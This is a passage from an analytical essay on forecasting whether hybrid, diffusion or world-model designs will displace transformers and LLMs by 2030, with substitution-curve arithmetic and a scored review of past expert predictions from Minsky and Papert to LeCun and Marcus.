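The team also trained a full-sized model, Olmo Hybrid. It is based on Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, in which three of every four attention layers attend only to nearby tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those local layers with DeltaNet layers and otherwise keeps most of the training recipe. It matched Olmo 3 7B's error on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer.

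Other results were more mixed. After pretraining on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code (17.1 against 19.6). After further training on selected data, it was also slightly ahead on code (32.9 against 32.1), but still trailed on a separate coding test. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both models used the same method for handling longer texts, and 85.0 with a newer method.

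This is much better evidence than comparing models from different companies, whose data and budgets also differ. But it is still only one comparison at one model size, run by the team that designed the hybrid, against a transformer with mostly local attention. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better on long texts, though it would have needed more compute.

The most useful result for dating a crossing comes from smaller controlled runs, in which Merrill and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two designs' exponents. The hybrid had a better coefficient, which means it needs a roughly constant fraction of the transformer's data at every scale. If that holds, the hybrid is already ahead and its lead won't grow, so there is no future crossing to date. With computing power growing fivefold a year, a saving of 35% equals about three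 months of growth, and a saving of 49% about five.

Two other studies suggest the result isn't peculiar to Olmo. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fits scaling curves to hybrids with different proportions of linear attention and finds that they consistently beat a model with only softmax attention. Seven linear layers to each softmax layer worked well at large compute budgets, and the developers used that ratio in one of their models. But linear attention alone was worse at retrieving details. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that linear and standard attention improve with size at similar rates in image models trained with captions.

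*Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, a sceptical forum post, argues that the designs promoted as avoiding attention's quadratic scaling either still scale quadratically in practice or do worse on tests of capability. A hybrid like Olmo's still scales quadratically. Only a quarter of its layers use full attention, so it makes a quarter as many comparisons, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples them. This is a fair objection to claims that hybrids have solved the problem of long texts, but it matters little for version A, which depends only on what the leading models use.

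The evidence for text diffusion is thinner. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, matched Llama 3 8B, a conventional model of the same size. LLaDA also did better than GPT-4o at tasks that require reversing what a model has learned, such as going from "A is B" to "B is A". But equal performance at one size doesn't give a scaling exponent, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether diffusion will pull ahead or fall behind at larger scales. Diffusion might still attract users through its speed, since Google's Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens per second.

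### From better to dominant

New methods often replace old ones along an S-shaped path, known as a substitution curve. The Fisher–Pry version describes the challenger's share of use, *f*, as

*f*/(1 − *f*) = exp(2*α*(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *t*₀ is the date when the challenger reaches half of all use, and *α* sets the speed of the change. The left-hand side is the challenger's share divided by the incumbent's. Its logarithm rises linearly with time, so two readings determine the whole curve.

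Suppose a challenger has 1% of use in one year and 5% in the next. The ratio of its share to the remaining share rises from 1/99 to 1/19, a 5.2-fold increase. The challenger reaches half of all use when this ratio is one, which is 99 times its starting value. If the ratio keeps growing 5.2-fold a year, that takes ln(99)/ln(5.2), or 2.8 years from the first reading. If the second reading is 3% instead of 5%, it takes 4.1 years. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.7 years in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

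If the forecaster is counting designs among 100 new models, the difference between 3% and 5% is only two models. One company releasing a few sizes of the same hybrid could move the predicted date by more than a year. A safer forecast would count each developer once or weight models by usage, and would wait for a third reading.

A forecaster also can't fit the curve directly to version A of the 2030 question, because it covers the leading models of only five developers, so the share can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. A wider group, such as all large open-weight models, would give a smoother early signal. But companies that publish their weights may not adopt a challenger at the same time as those that don't, so the forecaster would have to guess the delay.

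The curve assumes that the challenger will eventually replace the incumbent completely. Readings of 1% and 5% are equally consistent with a challenger that suits only some uses and whose share levels off at 40%. In that case, its share would reach 20% after about two years and never reach half. Forecasters can't determine the ceiling from early data, for the same reason that they can't determine a technology's limit from the early part of its performance S-curve.

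*Technological Parasitism* (2019) raises the more basic objection that technologies interact in other ways besides competing. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a hybrid, so its release gave linear attention a prominent user without taking one from softmax attention. Counting models that contain linear attention would show the challenger rising quickly, while counting models without softmax attention would show almost no change. Anyone fitting a curve for version A should count models by that version's rule for mixing layers.

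### What slows adoption down

The transformer took only two or three years to go from better to dominant, and it had the advantage of suiting the hardware of the time. Attention can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which is what graphics chips are good at, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order.

Hooker (2020) named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that loses can look like a failure for years. Hooker argued that the move to specialized chips was making it more expensive to explore unusual ideas. Rush made a similar argument when he explained why he expected to lose his bet.

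Linear attention needs far fewer operations than softmax attention when the text is long. But Buckman and Gelada (2024), in *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*, recall that early language models built this way trained more slowly than ordinary transformers, because fewer operations don't always mean less time on a graphics chip. Many researchers dismissed the approach as appealing only in theory. As their title indicates, Buckman and Gelada thought that was a mistake.

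A forecaster can account for hardware by measuring time or money instead of operations. If a hybrid needs 35% fewer tokens but takes 54% longer to process each one, it saves no time. Merrill and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the hybrid's dimensions until it trained at least as fast as Olmo 3 in early tests. The hardware lottery is therefore a weaker reason to expect hybrids to be delayed than it was a few years ago, but it could still hold back a design that needs a different kind of chip.

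Running costs also affect adoption, and hybrids are clearly cheaper to run. At 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer of a common memory-saving type stores 128 mebibytes of keys and values in Olmo 3's configuration, while the DeltaNet layer stores about one. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a small Microsoft hybrid with mostly Mamba layers could process ten times as much text in the same time. Companies that serve millions of users could adopt such a design to save money even if its answers were no better.

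Other delays come from technologies that the challenger depends on. EUV lithography was delayed by the lack of a bright enough light source, although the idea of using shorter wavelengths was sound. A new AI design similarly needs fast software for its layers, tools for reinforcement learning and systems for running it cheaply, all of which developers built for transformers over several years. When a challenger's main remaining problem is in one of these supporting technologies, progress there is a better guide to the takeover date than another benchmark result for the model.

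Hybrids can reuse most of this equipment. A DeltaNet layer takes the same queries, keys and values as an attention layer, so developers can swap one for the other and leave the rest of the network nearly unchanged. That speeds adoption, but it also makes it easier for transformer developers to borrow whatever gave a challenger its better exponent. If they do, the crossing comes later or never happens.

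Version A now depends less on performance than on whether at least three of the five leading developers will switch to hybrids by the end of 2030 and say so. Hybrids already seem slightly better than transformers with the same amount of computing, at least at the sizes researchers have compared carefully, and large developers have begun to use them. Lower running costs might persuade a company to change a design it trusts, even if a lead worth a few months of growth in computing power does not.

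Version B requires a challenger to LLMs themselves to get through both stages in the 4.1 years left. If the challenger first outperformed LLMs three years from now and had 1% of use at that point, it would not reach half of all use until autumn 2032, even on the faster of the two substitution curves. To reach half by the deadline, it would need its first 1% by about March 2028 on the faster curve, or now on the slower one.

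## Predictions about AI methods that can now be judged, 1965 to 2022

All the forecasting methods described so far rely on someone's judgement, and the people best placed to judge AI methods are those who work on them. Before relying on their predictions about 2030, a forecaster should check how their earlier ones turned out.

Each prediction below gets up to three verdicts: whether the method rose or fell as the expert said (direction), whether it did so by any deadline given (timing), and whether the expert's explanation held up (reason). The verdicts are separate because a prediction can be right in some of these ways and wrong in others. In his pendulum prediction, for example, Church was roughly right about when the field would change and why, but wrong about where it would go.

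### Minsky and Papert on multilayer networks

In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to the press. A perceptron has a grid of inputs and a layer of units, each connected to some of those inputs. An output unit multiplies the signal from each of these units by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only these weights.

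Around 1965 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to work out what such machines could not do. They published the results in their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*. The basic difficulty shows up in a task called exclusive-or, in which a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

Suppose the inputs have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *θ*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *θ* is at least 0. Either input alone should switch the unit on, so each weight must exceed *θ*. The two weights together then exceed 2*θ*, which is at least as large as *θ*, so any weights that meet these conditions also switch the unit on when both inputs are on.

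Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If the other weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, one active input gives the output a total of 1, which switches it on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. A perceptron needs at least one unit connected to the entire grid to tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, it needs units connected to more and more points as the grid grows, which means many hundreds of points for a 100 by 100 grid. An ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily, but a perceptron could not do them by combining many small local observations, which was what had made perceptrons attractive.

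Neural network researchers already knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good way to train the hidden units. Minsky and Papert wrote little about this. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reproduces the passage in which they report "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem, meaning a proof that training would succeed, but they gave no date.

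The judgement was wrong. In 1974 Paul Werbos described a workable method, backpropagation, in his doctoral thesis. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a change in each weight would affect the error. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which AlexNet and today's LLMs depend on.

Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer machines were correct, but they were wrong to expect deeper machines to disappoint in the same way. They could still point out that backpropagation came without a powerful convergence theorem and can settle on a poor set of weights. However, their word "sterile" was a prediction about the research as a whole, which produced useful results without the theorem.

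### How the perceptron dispute ended

Rosenblatt's side answered the criticism at the time. His colleague David Block pointed out in 1970 that people can't tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, so failing at that task didn't count against a model of human perception. He complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who led another neural network group, told Olazaran that the things the book proved impossible were "pretty much irrelevant", since his group was already working with more complicated networks.

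Few of these people were still able to prove it. Widrow had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. Funding for the neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out in 1966, and its researchers switched to robots that used symbolic AI. Rosenblatt couldn't raise the money for a larger machine and died in a boating accident in 1971. Many of the book's arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s and had contributed to this decline before the book appeared.

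Minsky and Papert had wanted that result. Minsky recalled that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" and to concern that funding was being wasted. Papert (1988) also conceded that readers had taken the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, though it had shown much less.

The quiet years of the 1970s are therefore not evidence that the 1969 judgement was sound. Few people were testing it, partly because they believed it. Henderson noticed the same self-fulfilling effect in lithography.

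Olazaran goes further and argues that the technical evidence never settled the dispute. In his account, symbolic AI won because it had stronger allies, including the funding agencies and the digital computer. That explains why the critics' reading of the proofs prevailed, but more money might not have made neural networks succeed in the 1960s. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. If Yovits was right, the field would have stalled because of that technology, which Minsky and Papert's mathematics didn't cover.

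### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

By 1984, expert systems, a form of symbolic AI, had attracted startups, large companies and military money. At that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript.

Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, would collapse when its autonomous vehicles failed to work. Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every AI startup would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this an "AI Winter", but he didn't think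 it was very likely to happen, "nor even a milder version of it".

The other speakers disagreed about what would follow if AI disappointed its customers:

- Ron Ohlander, of the US defence research agency DARPA, expected a shakeout among expert-system companies and makers of AI machines. He thought government funding would continue and probably grow, because such funding is hard to start but tends to last.
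- Roger Schank of Yale expected trouble. Big companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups produced too little, company presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department.
- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected at most an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank without bursting. He also criticized the belief that a system with 30,000 rules would succeed where smaller ones had failed.
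- John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on R1, an expert system in use at Digital Equipment Corporation, doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and adjust.

According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987. The Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Expert systems declined slowly, reaching their lowest point around 1993, and the Fifth Generation project quietly dropped its original goals during the 1990s.

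A milder version of the winter arrived within Drew McDermott's five years, but the full worst case did not, because the Japanese part of it came later. McDermott judged the winter unlikely, though he described it so well that people can easily remember him as having predicted it. If "not very likely" meant a 20% chance of at least a milder version, his Brier score is 0.64.

Schank was right about the direction but gave no date, and we can't infer from the order of events that complaints from company presidents caused the cuts. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was wrong about the money. John McDermott's general argument was reasonable, and some customers may well have behaved as he expected, but the overall result was not what he predicted. Chandrasekaran's point about rules held up best. Adding rules did not rescue expert systems, which stalled because extracting knowledge from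 human specialists was difficult.

None of these speakers predicted which method would take over. They were asking whether support for AI would last, and funding can fall without any change of method. In this case the leading method also changed, but someone could have correctly predicted the winter without foreseeing that statistical learning would follow.

An exchange with the audience was more useful evidence than the panel's speeches, because it suggested something a forecaster could count, the number of working expert systems. A member of the audience asked which expert systems other than R1 had succeeded in the previous five years and said he couldn't see any. John McDermott named several, but admitted that he didn't know how much companies used most of them or how much money they saved.

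Schank also told the panel about a prediction of his own that had failed. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do what he had in mind within ten years. He told the panel that he hadn't done it and might not manage it in fifty years.

### The Jackel–Vapnik bets

Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, and by 1995 people were already disagreeing about whether they would last. Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs that worked on them, made two bets, each with a deadline, with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines.

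In the first, Jackel bet that by 2000 researchers would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, explaining why large neural networks worked well on large collections of data. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, with a side condition that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. Jackel lost because there was no such theory by the deadline. Neural networks later succeeded without one.

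In the second, Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody sensible would still be using neural networks like those of 1995. He lost this bet. Banks and the US postal service had adopted such networks in the 1990s, and businesses used others to detect credit-card fraud. Yann LeCun, whose designs banks used to read cheques, told the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that he stopped working on neural networks from 1996 to 2002.

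Vapnik lost the bet because he had said "nobody", and one sensible user was enough to prove him wrong. He would have won if he had said that support vector machines would overtake neural networks in machine-learning research by 2005. One researcher recalls, in a web notebook called *neural nets*, that neural networks virtually disappeared from the proceedings of NIPS, a leading conference named after them. LeCun remembers a "black period" in which colleagues mocked the subject.

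Support vector machines deserved their lead because they took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. Many people concluded that backpropagation couldn't make good use of several layers. The main obstacles turned out to be practical and could be removed without any advance in theory. Computers were thousands of times too slow, and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. Researchers also tended to start training with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers.

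Neural networks had lost the lead by 2005 but regained it in 2012, so someone who won Vapnik's weaker bet could have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### What specialists expected before 2012

Some statisticians argued in 1994 that we couldn't expect statistical methods to discover complex structure by themselves. An object recognition program has to cope with changes in lighting, texture, shape and viewing angle. The statisticians regarded handwritten digits as a special case, because there are only ten digits and researchers had very large, comprehensive collections of examples.

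This argument implied that neural networks might do well on photographs if somebody collected enough of them, and ImageNet later provided 14 million. The statisticians were right that the outcome depended on the amount of data, but their conclusion was weaker than their argument because they assumed that amount wouldn't change.

The computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes came closer to making a forecast. *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets* (Wilkes, 2002) describes how he asked experts for examples of neural networks that had proved useful and followed up the one they mentioned most, the reading of handwritten American postcodes. By then the postal system had three modules for recognizing handwritten digits, one of which came from a Bell Labs neural network. Wilkes called this "a small but honourable niche".

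He thought it impossible to say how far neural networks would go, but did not expect rapid progress. He saw no signs that they would dominate character and scene recognition. He doubted them mainly because of a common argument that a neural network is a second-best solution, since if it works with very little human knowledge of the problem built in, a method with more such knowledge ought to work better.

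Wilkes was careful, and his statement about the signs in 2002 was probably true. It failed as a guide to the next ten years, because AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 by learning its own features from examples. The slow progress he expected did last for most of that time. He had noted that neural networks are "very hungry for computation", so he knew one of the conditions for their success, but he didn't ask when computing would be cheap enough to meet it.

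Opinion changed little in the following years. Understanding AI reports that in 2007 a mentor warned Fei-Fei Li, the creator of ImageNet, that she had taken her idea "way too far". In 2009, the organizers of a computer-vision conference assigned ImageNet to a poster session instead of a talk. Li recalls that before the 2012 result, most people in her field, herself included, saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact".

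One strong early signal came in 2009, when Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia graphics chips and was surprised by how well it worked. Hinton told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy the chips. But other signals were discouraging. Downloads of CUDA, the software that let people use those chips for scientific work, peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, so adoption looked weakest just before AlexNet appeared. Nvidia's share price had also dropped 70% by the end of 2008, although the financial crisis makes that hard to interpret.

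The doubters of 2008 were right that the neural networks they had seen did badly on large, complicated images. A forecaster would have learned more from following the size of image collections and the price of computing than from asking vision researchers whether neural networks had a future.

Hinton never stopped believing in neural networks, while even LeCun, who had a working product, gave up on them for six years. The eventual success of neural networks proved Hinton right about the direction, but it is not evidence that he could predict the timing. He set no deadline, and a belief held for decades without one will look like foresight whenever the event happens.

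### Hinton's call to start again, and the transformer

In 2017, when neural networks were dominant, Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method used to train them, and that his view was to "throw it all away and start again". The blog post *What Neural Nets Really Are* quotes these remarks from a report by the news site Axios from a conference in Toronto.

Hinton's statement was more advice to researchers than a forecast, and it had no deadline. If he meant that progress would stall until researchers replaced backpropagation, he was wrong. As of December 2026, developers still use it to train the leading models, which can do far more than those of 2017. If he meant only that a better method exists, the claim is still unresolved.

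Hinton was also developing capsule networks, which organize a network's units differently, but they haven't become a leading method. Capsule networks are an architecture and backpropagation is a training method, so even a great success for capsules would not by itself have provided the replacement he called for.

That same year, *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced the transformer, the architecture that became dominant. It replaced recurrence with attention but was still trained with backpropagation. Hinton expected a fundamental change in the learning algorithm, but the major change came in the architecture.

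Translation specialists could see at once that the transformer worked well, because it beat recurrent networks on tests they already used. Its spread to almost everything else was much harder to foresee. In 2018 Brooks still put the "next big thing" at least five years away, and Hao's study, published more than a year after the transformer paper, pointed to reinforcement learning instead. Neither Brooks nor Hao was a language specialist, so others may have foreseen it, but both cases show that well-informed observers of the field could miss the method that was about to lead it.

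A forecaster who said in 2018 that recurrent networks were finished would have been right about LSTMs within two years, since transformers were dominant by 2019 or 2020. The forecast now looks less accurate if it covered all recurrent designs, because hybrids such as Kimi K3 have brought recurrence back in layers that suit graphics chips better than LSTMs did.

### Why the tally is not a sample

| Prediction | Deadline | Direction | Timing | Reason |
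|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: extending perceptrons to many layers will be sterile | None | Wrong | No deadline to judge | Right for one layer, wrong for several |
| Drew McDermott, 1984: even a mild AI winter is unlikely | 1989 | Wrong | Wrong, cuts came in 1987 and 1988 | None given |
| Schank, 1984: disappointed companies will turn government against AI | None | Right | No deadline to judge | Plausible but unproven |
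| Ohlander, 1984: companies will fail but government money will continue | None | Half right | No deadline to judge | Wrong about government funding |
| John McDermott, 1984: disappointed customers will not withdraw support | None | Wrong | No deadline to judge | Wrong overall |
| Jackel, 1995: a theory will explain why large neural networks work | 2000 | Wrong | Missed | Success came without the theory |
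| Vapnik, 1995: nobody sensible will use 1995-style neural networks | 2005 | Wrong as worded, right about research fashion | Missed | The obstacles were mostly practical |
| Wilkes, 2002: no sign that neural networks will dominate character and scene recognition | None | Wrong as a guide to the future | Right that progress would be slow at first | Wrong, learned features beat built-in knowledge |
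| Hinton, 2017: discard backpropagation and start again | None | Not borne out so far | No deadline to judge | Still open |

Only one of the nine predictions is clearly right in direction, and the three with deadlines all failed. We can't conclude from the table that experts are nearly always wrong about the future of AI methods.

Most of these predictions are in the table because people still talk about them, and a famous expert's mistake makes a better story than a sensible forecast that came true. The table may therefore overstate how often experts were wrong. Suppose experts made 100 predictions and got 70 right. If historians remembered half of the mistakes but only a tenth of the successes, the record would contain 15 mistakes and 7 successes, and the experts would appear to have been wrong 68% of the time instead of 30%. The rates in this example are made up, because nobody knows the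 real ones.

People can also remember a forecast as more accurate than it was, especially when its wording was as loose as that of Brooks's forecast or Marcus's 2022 claim about a wall. The *AI winter* article attributes the 1984 warning to Schank and Minsky. Readers can easily forget that the man who introduced the scenario thought it unlikely, and that another panellist argued against it at length.

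The rows aren't independent either. Four come from one panel discussing the same events, and two from one pair of colleagues. A bet's result in the table also depends on which side is listed, because one side has to lose. Listing Jackel's side of the first bet and Vapnik's side of the second produces two errors, but the opposite sides would have produced two successes.

Most experts don't appear in the table. Thousands of researchers worked on other methods in the 1990s and 2000s without writing down what they expected of neural networks. Choosing a research topic expresses some opinion about the future, but it may also reflect what a supervisor knows or an agency will fund, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

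However often experts are wrong overall, these cases show that eminent people with sound technical arguments have misjudged even the direction of change, so one such person's opinion shouldn't move a forecast very far. Minsky and Papert, the statisticians of 1994 and Wilkes also made the same kind of mistake. They all described a real weakness, then assumed that the training methods, data or computing power behind it would stay much the same.

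This pattern is not a rule, because expert systems had an equally real weakness that nobody fixed in time. When an expert points to a weakness in LLMs, a forecaster still has to find out whether the conditions that cause it are changing.

To measure how often experts are right, someone would have to collect predictions before knowing the results. One way would be to take every forecast about methods, including unremarkable ones, from a conference's proceedings for a given year, write down what would count as success for each, and then score them.

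## Predictions since 2023 that large language models will be replaced

Since ChatGPT's release, several prominent researchers have predicted that something else will replace LLMs. Most of their deadlines have not passed, so most of the predictions can't be judged yet. Yann LeCun's predictions are the most useful to a forecaster because he has given dates more than once.

### LeCun's deadline

In March 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took part in a debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything. According to the blogger muhtasham, who attended, LeCun predicted that nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models five years later. An autoregressive model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates its answer one token at a time.

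LeCun repeated the prediction at Northeastern University two months later, according to an attendee's notes, published by bitdribble (2023) as *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*. Neither account is a transcript, but two people at different events wrote down almost the same words, so they probably reported him accurately. The university's report, Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, omits the five-year timeframe. It quotes him as saying that people should think of LLMs in the long run as Wikipedia, newspapers and the scientific literature combined, "but you can talk to it". If LLMs become that, many sensible people will still be using them in 2028, contrary to his prediction.

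At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said the shelf life of the LLM paradigm was "probably three to five years". He added that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". The second remark is quoted from AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) because the World Economic Forum's transcript, *Debating Technology*, is garbled at that point.

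Later in the session he dropped that qualification and said LLMs would not be with us in five years. He also predicted that a new paradigm would emerge within three to five years, at one point adding that this depended on his group's plan succeeding. These predictions describe different events, since a new kind of system could emerge in a laboratory by 2030 while LLMs remained central to nearly every product.

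He mentioned five years again in an April 2026 lecture, but this time about approaching human-level AI, not replacing LLMs. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that "at the very best", people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence.

| When he said it | What would happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nobody in their right mind uses autoregressive models | March 2028 |
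| May 2023 | The same, for autoregressive LLMs | May 2028 |
| January 2025 | LLMs are no longer the central component of AI systems | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| April 2026 | At best, people are convinced that AI is on a good path to human intelligence | April 2031 |

Between March 2023 and January 2025, LeCun's final deadline moved back by 22 months, exactly the time that had passed. This resembles the lithographers' joke that the end is always seven years away. But the 2025 range still begins in January 2028, so LeCun could fairly say that he widened his forecast instead of postponing it.

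The predicted event also became easier to achieve. "Nobody in their right mind" has the same flaw as Vapnik's "nobody sensible". Losing the central place is a much more reasonable test, which is why version B of the 2030 question uses it. The level of the prediction also changed. Text diffusion models are not autoregressive in the ordinary sense, so if they took over completely, the 2023 prediction would come true but the 2025 one would not.

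All of these forecasts are unresolved as of December 2026, and LLMs are still central to the leading systems. The starting figure of 20% for version B is equivalent to a constant chance of about 5.4% a year, which implies that LLMs have about a 7% chance of losing their central place by March 2028 and a 16% chance by January 2030. LeCun gave no probabilities, but he sounded far more confident than that, so his technical reasons have to justify the difference.

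### Errors that build up

At Davos, LeCun said that LLMs could not understand the physical world, keep a persistent memory, reason, or plan complex actions. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he gave a mathematical argument for this, declaring autoregressive LLMs "doomed" because their errors accumulate.

Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

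P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that the model can never get back. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong notices and corrects itself with probability *r* at each token. Over a long answer, the chance that it is on track at any given point settles at

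*r*/(*r* + *e*)

With *r* at 0.02, that is 95%, however long the answer gets. Both rates are made up, and a model that rarely corrects its mistakes would do much worse. But the exponential decline comes from the assumption about recovery, not from writing one token at a time.

In notes from 2023, Bitdribble already allowed that a planner or a chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes out before its answer) could solve the problem. Developers have since built models that work this way. These models may weaken LeCun's argument, though he could reply that they are no longer the plain autoregressive LLMs he was criticizing. That reply would make his 2023 forecast easier to fulfil, but not version B, which counts such models as LLMs.

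### Why video is harder than text

LeCun's argument about the physical world is stronger. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited. A program that predicted video the same way would need a probability for every possible next frame. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

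The program could instead make a single best guess for each pixel, but uncertainty would then blur the picture. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two pictures, which shows a faint ball on each side. In his slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) cites his own 2016 research on this problem. Modern video generators avoid the blur by choosing one outcome and making up plausible details. LeCun thinks this hides the problem, because a robot has to predict what will happen, and a convincing picture of a different outcome doesn't help with that.

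His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns an earlier piece of video, *x*, into a list of numbers that describes it in the abstract. It does the same for a later piece, *y*, and a predictor then tries to get from the first description to the second. Training reduces

prediction error = ‖Pred(Enc(*x*)) − Enc(*y*)‖²

The system does not have to predict pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In LeCun's example from the Northeastern talk, a camera pans across a lecture room. A system shown half the room could predict more people in the other half, and roughly where they sit, but not their hairstyles.

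This creates a new problem, called collapse. If the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every video, the prediction error can be zero even though the system has learned nothing. Contrastive methods prevent this by also training the system on pairs that don't belong together, for which the error should be high. Regularized methods add a penalty that keeps the encoder's output informative.

A system with a good predictor could plan. It would start from the present state, imagine an action, predict the next state, and repeat this for a sequence of actions. It would then search for the sequence with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty might be the distance to a destination or how empty a robot's battery is. Engineers already control machines this way, usually with a model they wrote by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn the model from observation.

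Long plans need several levels of detail. A traveller going from Boston to New York decides to catch a train, then works out how to reach the station, then how to leave the building, rather than planning the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. In 2023 LeCun called learning to plan at several levels "completely virgin territory", so his proposed replacement for LLMs had a large unsolved problem.

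LeCun also argues from quantities of data that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. An LLM might train on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, which adds up to about the same amount. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next. His conclusion also covers only text, and developers already train some LLMs on images and video.

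If LeCun is right, LLMs will be poor at controlling robots. But they may still keep their lead in writing, programming and answering questions, because these tasks mostly involve working with symbols.

### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will change. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

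The results are modest so far. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports LeCun's statement that the company's V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in video. This is relevant because a system that notices impossible events must have learned something about what is possible, but this ability is still far from what is needed to plan a trip to New York. In late May 2026, Tech Times covered research papers from LeCun's circle that supported JEPA's training target in theory but found that current models remained brittle.

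AMI Labs isn't trying to replace chatbots directly. LeCun named industrial process control, power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing as applications, and he left Meta partly because it doesn't sell to such customers. AMI Labs could therefore succeed in all its chosen markets without affecting version B, which depends on a ranking of text models. For version B to come true through AMI's work, someone would have to turn a world model into a better general assistant than an LLM by 2030. A general assistant built on JEPA would be stronger evidence of that than further funding.

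The technology news site TNW points out that LeCun isn't neutral, because his criticism of LLMs also promotes his own company. That is fair, but he was making the same prediction in 2023, when his employer, Meta, was developing LLMs. Bitdribble suspected a different interest at the time, because Meta didn't sell cloud services or AI models and so could benefit if LLMs became cheap and ordinary. Neither interest shows that he is wrong, and the people who defend LLMs most strongly also run companies that sell them.

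### Marcus and other sceptics

Gary Marcus, who argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, makes predictions each year and grades them himself. He judged 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 correct, or 94%, which is about what one would hope for at that level of confidence.

The score is little evidence of whether he can foresee a change of method. Several of the results he lists are things that didn't happen, such as the arrival of AGI or a solution to LLM hallucinations. Someone who predicts every year that AGI won't arrive in the next twelve months will be right every year until it does. Such forecasts can be useful, especially when others are promising the opposite, but they don't test whether the forecaster can recognize a successor.

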